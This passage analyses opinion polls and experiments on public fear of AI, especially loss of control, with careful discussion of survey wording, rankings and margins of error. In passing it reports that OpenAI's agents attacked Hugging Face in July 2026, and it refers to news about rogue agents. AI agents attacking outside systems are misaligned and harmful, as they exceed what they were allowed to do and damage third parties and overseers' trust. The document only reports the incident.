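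The GovAI survey from 2019 is an early baseline, but its questions differ too much from recent ones to measure change. It found that 28% of people saw at least a 60% chance that AI would cause widespread harm, intended or not. Politico's figure is more than twice as high, but it counts anyone who saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In another Reuters/Ipsos poll two years later, 58% agreed that it could risk the future of humankind. The wording changed, so the three-point difference doesn't show that fear fell. But the 2023 result shows that alarm was already common about six months after ChatGPT's release.

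Polls give better evidence when they repeat a question. Gallup (2026) has asked for several years whether AI does more harm than good, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked twice in 2026 what impact people expected AI to have. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports how many registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

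| What the pollster counted | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Extremely or very worried (Fox News) | 56% in late 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| Negative impact expected (Annenberg) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
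| Negative impact on society now (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

Opinion seems to have worsened between 2025 and early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The largest rise, 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls, had occurred by March. Annenberg's surveys then showed a small fall, but the margin of error on the difference between its two surveys is about five points, so opinion may not have changed. Nearly all the interviews for the second survey took place before the July disclosures.

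However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. This may be consistent with Fox News's findings, since people who use AI every day may feel less uneasy about it while thinking that society has more to worry about.

The Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36% to 39% seems to offer the missing comparison, since it covers the weeks after the incidents became public. But chance alone could explain a change of that size. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is

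1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two polls and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference is 3.8 points, and weighting raises it to about four. So the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

A pollster would need to interview about 4,000 people in each poll, or somewhat more to allow for weighting, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise of three points. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed over 4,000 in August 2025, but polls that large cost more.

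The Straits Times noted that 39% was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. This is only weak evidence that opinion changed. If opinion had stayed the same and the poll had run monthly, the last of the seven readings from March to September would still have been the highest about one time in seven by chance.

Both the August and September polls took place after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, so comparing them would not measure the effect of the incidents, even with a larger sample. That would require comparing a poll from June or early July with one from August. The change from August to September could equally reflect the warnings of early September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned in public and Amodei called for a slower pace. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for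 a slowdown.

Pollsters also asked whether AI was having a negative impact on society, not how worried people were, and a person might answer that while thinking of schoolwork, electricity bills or fake videos. Only 11% said the impact was positive, and the remaining half were unsure or did not answer. A small rise in the negative share might mean that some undecided people had made up their minds, while people with firm views had not changed them.

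Polls about the pace of AI also allow a before-and-after comparison, though they come from different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. The incidents made no visible difference to these figures.

But Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers about pace add up to 99%, so almost nobody skipped the question. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents, 75% (63 of the remaining 84 points) said "too quickly", which would mean the share had *fallen* by ten points by September. That seems unlikely after such a summer, and AP-NORC's format probably led people without a firm view to choose "about right".

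Some evidence suggests that worry has risen recently. YouGov headlined its report on a poll of September 18–21 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Months of news about rogue agents very likely worried some people. But worry was already high enough before July that the incidents can't be its main cause, and any later increase was probably modest.

None of the repeated questions in the table is specifically about control. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of people who expected AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% to 70%. Fear for jobs could account for much of the growing negativity about AI, so the table doesn't show whether fear of losing control rose, fell or stayed the same.

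### Whether the questions create the worry

A sceptic might say that these polls produce the fear they report. Someone who has never thought about AI dominating humans might assume the issue is serious because a pollster asks about it, say she is "somewhat" concerned, and forget about it within an hour.

Some questionnaires give people much more to worry about. In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that concerns about AI were widespread, including among people who develop it. It mentioned bad actors who could use AI to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons. It had also described AI's benefits, so it did not present only one side. Such surveys are meant to show what people think after hearing the arguments, so their results would be poor evidence of how worried people were beforehand.

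Most of the polls above gave people much less of a briefing, and it is possible to put a rough limit on how much prompting might have added. Suppose that a share w of the public really sees a high risk, and that a share a of everyone else says so only because the question suggests it. The poll then records

recorded share = w + a(1 − w)

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. If prompting works equally on every item, a can't be more than 33%, because a larger value would have pushed the extinction figure higher. In the most extreme case, nobody really saw a high risk of extinction and all of the 33% came from prompting. For hacking, where the poll recorded 73%, the real share would then be

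(0.73 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 60%

The same calculation reduces the share concerned about people losing the ability to make their own decisions from 62% to about 43%. So prompting might account for a sizeable part of these figures, but even in the extreme case a majority is still concerned about hacking. The calculation assumes that prompting affects every item equally, but people may go along more readily with a danger that sounds plausible, such as hacking, than with the end of humanity.

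Even with this calculation, the objection applies to the extinction figure, which would fall to zero in the extreme case. The objection is therefore strongest for the least familiar dangers, which may include loss of control.

Some pollsters make people choose between two statements, so a habit of saying yes can't explain the majorities they find. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News had found a similar split in December 2025, when eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement. The choice is still slightly loaded, since hardly anyone wants to be against safety.

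The objection is also weaker against trends. If a question creates some worry, it should create about as much in 2026 as in 2025, provided the wording and the questions before it stay the same. Prompting therefore can't easily explain Quinnipiac's 11-point rise, even if it raised both figures.

The sceptic's best evidence may be that people seem to do little about the fears they report. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain notes that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't choose AI as a top issue. They make up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

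Perhaps many respondents didn't mean what they said about extinction. But voters may also expect the disaster to be decades away and have more urgent worries, such as rent, or they may see no point in choosing an issue that no politician seems able to fix. The truck driver who brought up *Terminator* told AP that he didn't know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it.

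## Where loss of control ranks when people must choose

Few surveys about AI fears make people choose between dangers, although news stories often present the results as rankings of what people fear most. Usually people tick or rate each danger separately, and the researchers sort the results afterwards. Loss of control came last in one such survey. Another listed two versions of it, which came seventh and thirteenth. When people explained their fears in their own words, it came third.

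### Anthropic's twenty harms

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2026), 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. Job loss was the most common worry in every state.

Anthropic also reports that people worried less about AI "going rogue" than about misuse such as crime, surveillance and terrorism. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation worried 27%, the lowest share for any of the 20 harms listed, according to a caption to the company's chart in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

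Respondents could pick as many harms as they liked. They flagged each one that concerned them personally and then rated their worry on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Only three harms worried a majority, so each of the other 17 must have worried between 27% and 50%. Adding up the shares gives the average number of worries per person, which lies between

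(64 + 56 + 52 + 17 × 27) / 100 ≈ 6.3

and

(64 + 56 + 52 + 17 × 50) / 100 ≈ 10.2

Because people had so many worries each, last place means only that fewer of them worried about rogue AI than about any other harm.

The 27% is far below the 69% who told Verasight a few months earlier that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. Verasight asked people how concerned they were about each issue, whereas people skimming the 20 harms in Anthropic's survey could leave one unflagged without having decided that it didn't worry them. People may also find the destruction of civilisation less believable than domination, and the word "personally" may have steered them towards dangers in their own lives. The two results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

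Anthropic, an AI company, paid for this survey and chose the list of options. That choice could have influenced the results despite YouGov's involvement and the very large sample, which gave a national margin of error of ±0.6 points. It isn't obvious which answer would have suited Anthropic. Widespread fear of rogue AI would have supported its chief executive's warnings, but it could also have turned people against the company.

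Cognitive dependency further complicates the result because it resembles a passive loss of control. If loss of control is defined broadly enough to include it, one form ranked second in this survey and another ranked last.

When Anthropic asked people for the top three things that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development for the sake of safety. These answers are weak evidence of fear of rogue AI, because someone might want slower development to protect jobs or children.

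### Three choices from a list

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the polling company JL Partners asked more than 3,000 Americans for their top three concerns about AI. *America's AI Fears Exposed*, an unsigned blog post and so a weak source for a poll, reports that 37% chose AI-enabled fraud, 32% inaccurate chatbots, 28% surveillance and 24% intelligent robots that lower human creativity. Lack of transparency and effects on education each got 19%, and political bias in AI got 18%. The post also reports that 14% ranked danger to children as their greatest concern.

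The post mentions neither loss of control nor job loss. If everyone chose three concerns, the shares should add up to 300%, but the seven top-three figures total only 177%, which leaves 123 points missing. Fraud came first at 37%, so danger to children can account for at most 37 of those points. At least 86 points must therefore belong to concerns that the post doesn't name. None of these can exceed 37% either, so there must be at least three. Loss of control might be one of them, in which case at most 37% chose it.

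### Sixteen concerns, one at a time

Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran a smaller study in October 2025. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes how 403 Americans recruited online saw 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). From the highest average to the lowest, the order was:

1. misinformation
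2. scams and manipulation
3. authoritarian control
4. job loss
5. concentration of power
6. autonomous weapons
7. ceding more and more control to AI
8. ideological bias
9. plagiarism of human work
10. bias and discrimination
11. inequality
12. people secretly using AI
13. superintelligence
14. low-quality AI content
15. relationships with AI
16. suffering by AI systems

Three of these items involve human control. In the seventh, automated systems gradually take over more of society's functions and people have less say. The superintelligence item is closer to the strict definition of loss of control, since it describes an AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. The weapons in sixth place kill "without meaningful human oversight", although an army might have chosen to use them that way.

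The gap between seventh and thirteenth place may mean very little. In a shorter account of the study, Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, says that the concerns below the top three clustered closely together. Chance alone could reorder neighbours in such a cluster. When the same n people rate two items, the margin of error on the gap between the averages is

1.96 × s × √(2(1−r)/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and r is the correlation between the two items. The average correlation in this study was 0.48. If s was about 1.2, which is an assumption, two concerns had to differ by roughly 0.12 points on the five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation.

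Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), including superintelligence, which came thirteenth. People who worried about one thing also tended to worry about the rest. A single underlying factor, which Travis M. interprets as a person's overall concern about AI, accounted for about half the variation in the answers.

Participants could rate only the items on a list, which Travis M. acknowledges left out environmental damage, the effects of data centres on their neighbours, a possible financial bubble and children's access to unsuitable content. Including any of these might have pushed loss of control further down the ranking.

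### What people write without a list

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults on June 9–15, 2025, for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The 57% who rated AI's risks for society as high or very high explained their main reason in their own words. Of these, 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% about the effect on accurate information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other harmful uses. New Space Economy (2025) reports from the same survey that only 9% gave job loss.

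Dependency and misinformation, second and third in Anthropic's survey, roughly match the top two answers here, in the same order. But job loss falls from first place to below the top four, while control rises from last to third. Control might even be second, because the margin of error on the gap between 18% and 17% is about two points among the approximately 2,860 people who rated the risks as high.

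People may readily pick job loss from a list, yet think of something else when asked why AI is risky for society. Those who answered the latter question were already inclined to see danger. They made up 57% of American adults, and 17% of them mentioned control, or about one in ten of all adults. The true share might be higher, since some of the other adults might also have mentioned control if they had answered it.

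However, the category probably covers more than fears of rogue AI. Pew Research Center's example quotes a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI and that the technology would advance faster than people could anticipate its effects. Others in the 17% may have been thinking of rogue AI, but Pew does not give a separate figure for them.

Some answers would be hard to classify. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, one young woman fears that AI will become too advanced and that many people will come to rely on it. Researchers could count this as a fear about control or about dependency. Dozens of respondents in the same poll wrote about AI's use of water and energy, which Clearer Thinking's list did not include.

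When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February 2026 what type of AI came to mind first, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. A chatbot is unlikely to take over anything, so people who picture one may think of wrong answers before they think of an AI disobeying people.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) supports this. In the study, 960 Americans were asked to imagine using a fictional chatbot in scenarios based on reported incidents. The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as a developer's misuse of data.

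That blind spot matters more for uncorrectable errors than for loss of control. In one scenario, the user asks Waso for nut-free recipes to cook for a friend with an allergy. The user can check a recipe for nuts but can't inspect the system's training data. If people mostly notice the visible mistake, they may assume that someone can correct it as easily as a misprint. The scenarios can't show how people would rank loss of control, because Waso only produces text and pictures.

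### AI among other fears

The Chapman Survey of American Fears compares fears about AI with fears about other things, while the surveys above compare AI dangers with each other. Chapman University's *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2025* (2025) states that the research company SSRS carried out the 2025 survey between March 24 and April 8. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) gives the share of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of each of 67 things. Corrupt government officials came first at 69.1%. AI replacing people in the workforce came 17th at 49.2%, just behind North Korea using nuclear weapons.

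The survey had no item about losing control of AI. The closest item, "technology that I don't understand", frightened 25.9% of respondents and ranked 57th, slightly ahead of small, enclosed spaces. It is a poor substitute, since someone could fear AI precisely because they understand it very well.

The 2026 survey, conducted in the spring, included more AI items. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time. Corrupt officials stayed first, AI harming the political process came third, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI hurting the environment came just behind high medical bills, which were 18th. The top 25 also included AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships. None of the AI fears that Marketplace mentions is about control.

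Fear of AI may have risen sharply in a year, but the AI items that reached the top ten had no counterpart on the 2025 list, so we can't tell how they would have ranked then. The one AI item that appeared in both years, about replacing workers, seems to have slipped from 17th to the low twenties. AI as a subject ranked higher partly because Chapman asked about more AI fears.

Chapman's respondents rated each fear separately, so they didn't have to choose either. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a presentation prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, reports a true forced choice, using a method called maxdiff. Typically, each person sees a few issues at a time and picks the most and least important, then does the same with other combinations. The simplest score for an issue is

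(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

If people saw an issue 200 times and chose it as most important 20 times and least important 60 times, it would score −0.2. This method can rank even a long list of issues.

In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues facing America, although it was rising faster than any other issue Blue Rose Research tracked. Navigator Research also reported, in a chart title, that few people prioritise AI as a top issue. In the poll for The Argument, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. If AI as a whole ranks this low, fear of losing control of it is unlikely to decide many votes.

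The table compares the surveys. For JL Partners, the number of options assumes that everyone chose three.

| Survey | How people answered | Options | What came first | Where control came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Flagged any number, then rated them | 20 | Job loss (64%) | Last (rogue AI, 27%) |
| JL Partners, December 2025–February 2026 | Chose three | At least 11 | AI-enabled fraud (37%) | No figure reported |
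| Clearer Thinking, October 2025 | Rated each | 16 | Misinformation | 7th (ceding control) and 13th (superintelligence) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Own words | No list | Erosion of human abilities and connections (27%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Chapman University, spring 2025 | Rated each | 67 | Corrupt officials (69.1%) | No such item |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Forced choice | 40 | Not AI, which came 30th | No such item |

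The two surveys that made people choose among concerns have no result for loss of control. The rankings that include it come from surveys where people could say they were worried about every concern, or where they answered in their own words.

### How splitting and merging items moves a rank

Two items on the Chapman list that mean almost the same thing ranked 18 places apart. "Terrorist attack" frightened 49.9% of people and came 15th, while "terrorism" frightened 42.0% and came 33rd. Rewording an item about loss of control could easily move it as far.

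Splitting an item has a different effect, which depends on how people answer. When each person picks one danger, splitting a danger into separate items divides the people who would have picked it. Suppose 100 people choose their greatest fear from each of three versions of a list, and none changes their mind between versions.

| Number choosing each (all figures invented) | Misuse as one item | Misuse split | Misuse and control both split |
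|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| People misusing AI | 40 | – | – |
| Fraud | – | 17 | 17 |
| Surveillance | – | 13 | 13 |
| Terrorism | – | 10 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 25 | – |
| Gradual loss of control | – | – | 14 |
| Rogue AI | – | – | 11 |

Loss of control ranks last on the first list and second on the next. The final list splits it into two items, which rank third and fifth. A campaigner could make loss of control look more important by keeping it as one item and splitting up the other dangers, or less important by splitting it and keeping the others whole.

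When people can tick or rate everything, splitting an item doesn't take supporters away from it, but merging two items can still add some. The share of people who worry about at least one of two dangers is

a + b − both

where a and b are the shares for each danger and "both" is the share who worry about the two together. Take rogue AI (27%) and cognitive dependency (56%) in Anthropic's survey. If the two worries were unrelated, about 15% of people would have both, and 27 + 56 − 15 = 68% would have at least one. A merged item would then beat job loss. But worries about AI tend to go together. If everyone who feared rogue AI also feared dependency, the merged item would stay at 56% and in second place.

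If Anthropic had combined crime, surveillance and terrorism into one item, rogue AI would still have ranked last, but out of 18 items instead of 20. A last-place item can move up only if its own wording changes or if the list gains something that worries people even less. On Clearer Thinking's list, low-quality content, AI relationships and AI suffering ranked below superintelligence. Without those three items, superintelligence would have ranked last of 13, so the two surveys agree more than their rankings suggest.

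Researchers who code open-ended answers make the same kind of decision after people reply. If Pew Research Center had counted the erosion of human abilities as a form of losing control, the combined share would have been 44%, easily the largest, assuming each answer belonged to only one category. Moving the whole category would stretch the definition too far, since it includes laziness and weaker friendships, but a researcher using the broadest definitions of loss of control could defend moving at least some of those answers.

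### Whether people don't care or think it is far off

The low rankings may mean that people care little about losing control of AI. Anthropic's survey is the best evidence for this because it did not force respondents to choose between fears. They could report worry about both rogue AI and job loss, yet 73% did not report being even somewhat worried about rogue AI. Competition from more pressing fears can't fully explain that.

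The other reading is that people do care, but think the danger is far off, unlikely, or unlikely to affect them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. In its October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 48.6% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it would be for themselves. Similarly, 43% of Clearer Thinking's participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. People asked about their personal concerns would therefore tend to choose scams and jobs over a danger to civilisation.

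People may also doubt that today's systems can disobey. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. Someone who believes this could think a rogue AI would be terrible but see no reason to worry about one yet. Similarly, Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, apart from misinformation and unhelpful answers.

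Distance alone does not explain this, though. Cognitive dependency came second in Anthropic's survey, but only about a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow. For most of them, the fear was about the future or other people. In Chapman's 2025 survey, more people feared Russia using nuclear weapons (53.7%) than being unemployed (44.6%), and more feared global warming and climate change (48.8%) than climate change affecting where they live (41.5%).

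These fears may all be ones that people can picture from something that has already happened. Nuclear weapons have killed people, and Anthropic points out that each of the most common AI fears had a precedent in an earlier technology. Factory automation eliminated jobs, smartphones made people dependent, and social media spread false stories. In late 2025, rogue AI had few precedents outside fiction. This would explain why gradual loss of control ranks so much higher than sudden loss, since anyone who has relied on a satnav has some idea of what dependency feels like.

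The second reading fits more of the evidence, as long as "less near" includes "harder to imagine". It explains how people can be, on average, more than somewhat concerned about superintelligence and still rank it thirteenth. But some of the 73% presumably considered the idea of rogue AI and dismissed it, rather than fearing it and being distracted by rent and fraud.

A pollster could test the two readings by asking people twice to choose the greatest danger from AI, once for the coming year and once for 20 years from now. If people think loss of control is a distant danger, many more should choose it for the later date. If they don't care about it, few should choose it for either.

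Another limitation is that all the surveys in the table ended before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If familiarity drives these rankings, loss of control should have risen since, because the attack gave people a real example of it. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly but says the questions will change as new topics come up. The 27% will be a useful baseline only if the company asks about rogue AI in the same words and keeps the rest of the list similar.

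## Who is more afraid, and what changes people's minds

The surveys that ranked AI fears against each other covered only Americans. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that respondents' most common concerns included loss of human control over advanced AI, job loss and misuse. Many said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety.

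If the respondents answered in their own words, the result resembles Pew Research Center's, in which loss of control came third among Americans' unprompted answers. But GZERO Media doesn't give the question's wording or the share of people who named each fear, so loss of control may have come just behind job loss or far behind it. News of the attack on Hugging Face can't have influenced the answers, because GZERO Media's article appeared on June 22, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

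### Richer and poorer countries

Public First surveyed people in eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Asked whether AI would make society better or worse, people in the United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

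GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes for economic growth, and notes that people in richer countries worry a lot about AI replacing office and entry-level jobs. Trust in government may also matter. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. They may see the same dangers as people elsewhere but expect the authorities to deal with them.

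In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40% of Generation Z (people now in their teens and twenties) in both India and the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious", the highest share in any country surveyed. Indonesia and South Africa followed at 39%. China was near the bottom at about 13%, along with Italy, Thailand and Japan.

Brazil's ranking also differs between surveys. Brazilians were among the most hopeful people in one survey, but among the most concerned in Pew Research Center's (2025) 25-country survey from early 2025. About half of them were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, as were about half of Americans, Italians, Australians and Greeks, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. Brazilians may have meant both answers, since someone can expect AI to improve society and still worry about what it will do to daily life.

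Some of the difference could come from who answered the surveys. Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in Brazil, India, Nigeria and seven other countries, so it could reach people who are rarely online. Internet polls in poorer countries tend to over-represent educated city dwellers, who may have more to gain from AI.

Rich countries also differ in their attitudes to AI in ways that national wealth can't explain. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey of nine such countries. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 31–36% thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

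### Fear of losing control outside the United States

None of these questions about benefits and dangers is specifically about control. A survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, comes closer. In June 2025 it polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite it as one of several polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about loss-of-control scenarios. In the Seismic survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

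When the pollster asked about each worry separately, about as many respondents worried about control of AI as about jobs. But they considered AI as a whole less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The gap between rating and ranking questions thus seems to exist in Europe as well as in the United States.

In the nine-country survey, YouGov asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% in each country chose robots or AI, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. But extinction is a much narrower outcome than loss of control.

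People's confidence in AI also depends on what pollsters call it. In an international Ipsos survey, 51% of people had confidence in "narrow" AI, such as translation tools and spam filters, but confidence was lower when they heard the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* suggests that these terms make people imagine machines beyond human control. People might also have less confidence in something that doesn't exist yet.

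### Age, sex, party and use of AI

Pollsters seldom break down who fears losing control of AI, so most of the evidence concerns general attitudes to the technology. The table, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows the share of Americans who, in June and July 2026, expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years. Heavy users had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and light users had used it less often.

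| Group | On the United States | On jobs | On privacy and data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Light users | 40% | 59% | 69% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 57% | 69% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| Aged 30–49 | 42% | 57% | 72% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 50% | 64% |
| Democrats | 41% | 66% | 74% |
| Independents | 46% | 57% | 68% |
| Republicans | 36% | 50% | 65% |

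Young adults were more negative about AI than older people. Ipsos (2026) also found younger people more nervous and less excited about AI internationally, and it mentions graduates entering an uncertain labour market. In the Annenberg survey, the youngest adults were more negative than the oldest by 19 points about AI's effect on jobs and by 32 points about its effect on the environment. Young people's nervousness may therefore have more to do with work and the environment than with AI escaping human control.

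Women tend to be more worried than men. Trippenbach and colleagues report that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. In Britain, 30% of men thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. The same study found that 41% of the public were afraid of AI, but did not show what they feared it would do.

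The five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI's overall impact could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. The gap on regulation is larger, though most Democrats (80%) and most Republicans (58%) said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Use of AI has the strongest relationship with people's overall outlook, but almost none with their expectations about jobs and privacy. Heavy users might be generally hopeful because AI helps them at work, while knowing as well as anyone that they could lose their jobs to it. Fear of losing control could follow either pattern, and these figures can't show which.

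The gap between heavy users and non-users in the table does not show that using AI reassures people, because people who dislike AI may avoid it in the first place. In an invented example, 400 out of 1,000 people have a negative view of AI before they ever try it, and 30% of them become users, compared with 60% of everyone else. Of the 480 users, 120 (25%) are then negative, compared with 280 (54%) of the 520 non-users. This is close to the gap in the table, even though nobody in the example has changed their opinion.

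Adults under 30 were much more negative than those aged 65 and over, even though more of them were heavy users (about 37%, compared with 21%). This also complicates the idea that use reassures people, since something other than use must be affecting younger adults' views.

The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between became more hopeful. There would still be some doubt about whether using AI was the cause, because a new job could both lead someone to use AI and make them more hopeful. A firmer test would be to give a random half of a group of non-users a reason to use AI for several months, then compare the fears of the two halves.

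### Whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms

Experiments of this kind are less common than surveys. Of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 12.4% used survey experiments, and hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence. The robot experiments described earlier changed what people believed about a machine's autonomy. A larger set of experiments tested a common objection to extinction warnings by varying what people read about the dangers of AI.

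Critics object that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

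The argument assumes that people can worry about only so much, so a dramatic story about the future leaves them less concerned about biased algorithms or fake videos. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical catastrophe than what their products do now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

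In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then judged three kinds of outcome: existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For each, they judged how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their answers.

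| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
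| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions, so if all of them had been wrong, about 69 × 0.05 ≈ 3 or 4 would have passed by luck. The adjustment allows for this by making each test stricter.

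If existential headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the estimated effects on ratings of those risks would be negative, but only one of the seven is. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A similar fall in June would have been stronger evidence of distraction, but the change then was slightly positive. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 for June implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect that month probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

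*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to extinction warnings, accepts this finding but objects that Hoes called the fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. In February, people who read about existential danger also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which fits the post's title. But the June experiment supports this only weakly, so the safest reading is that existential warnings left concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

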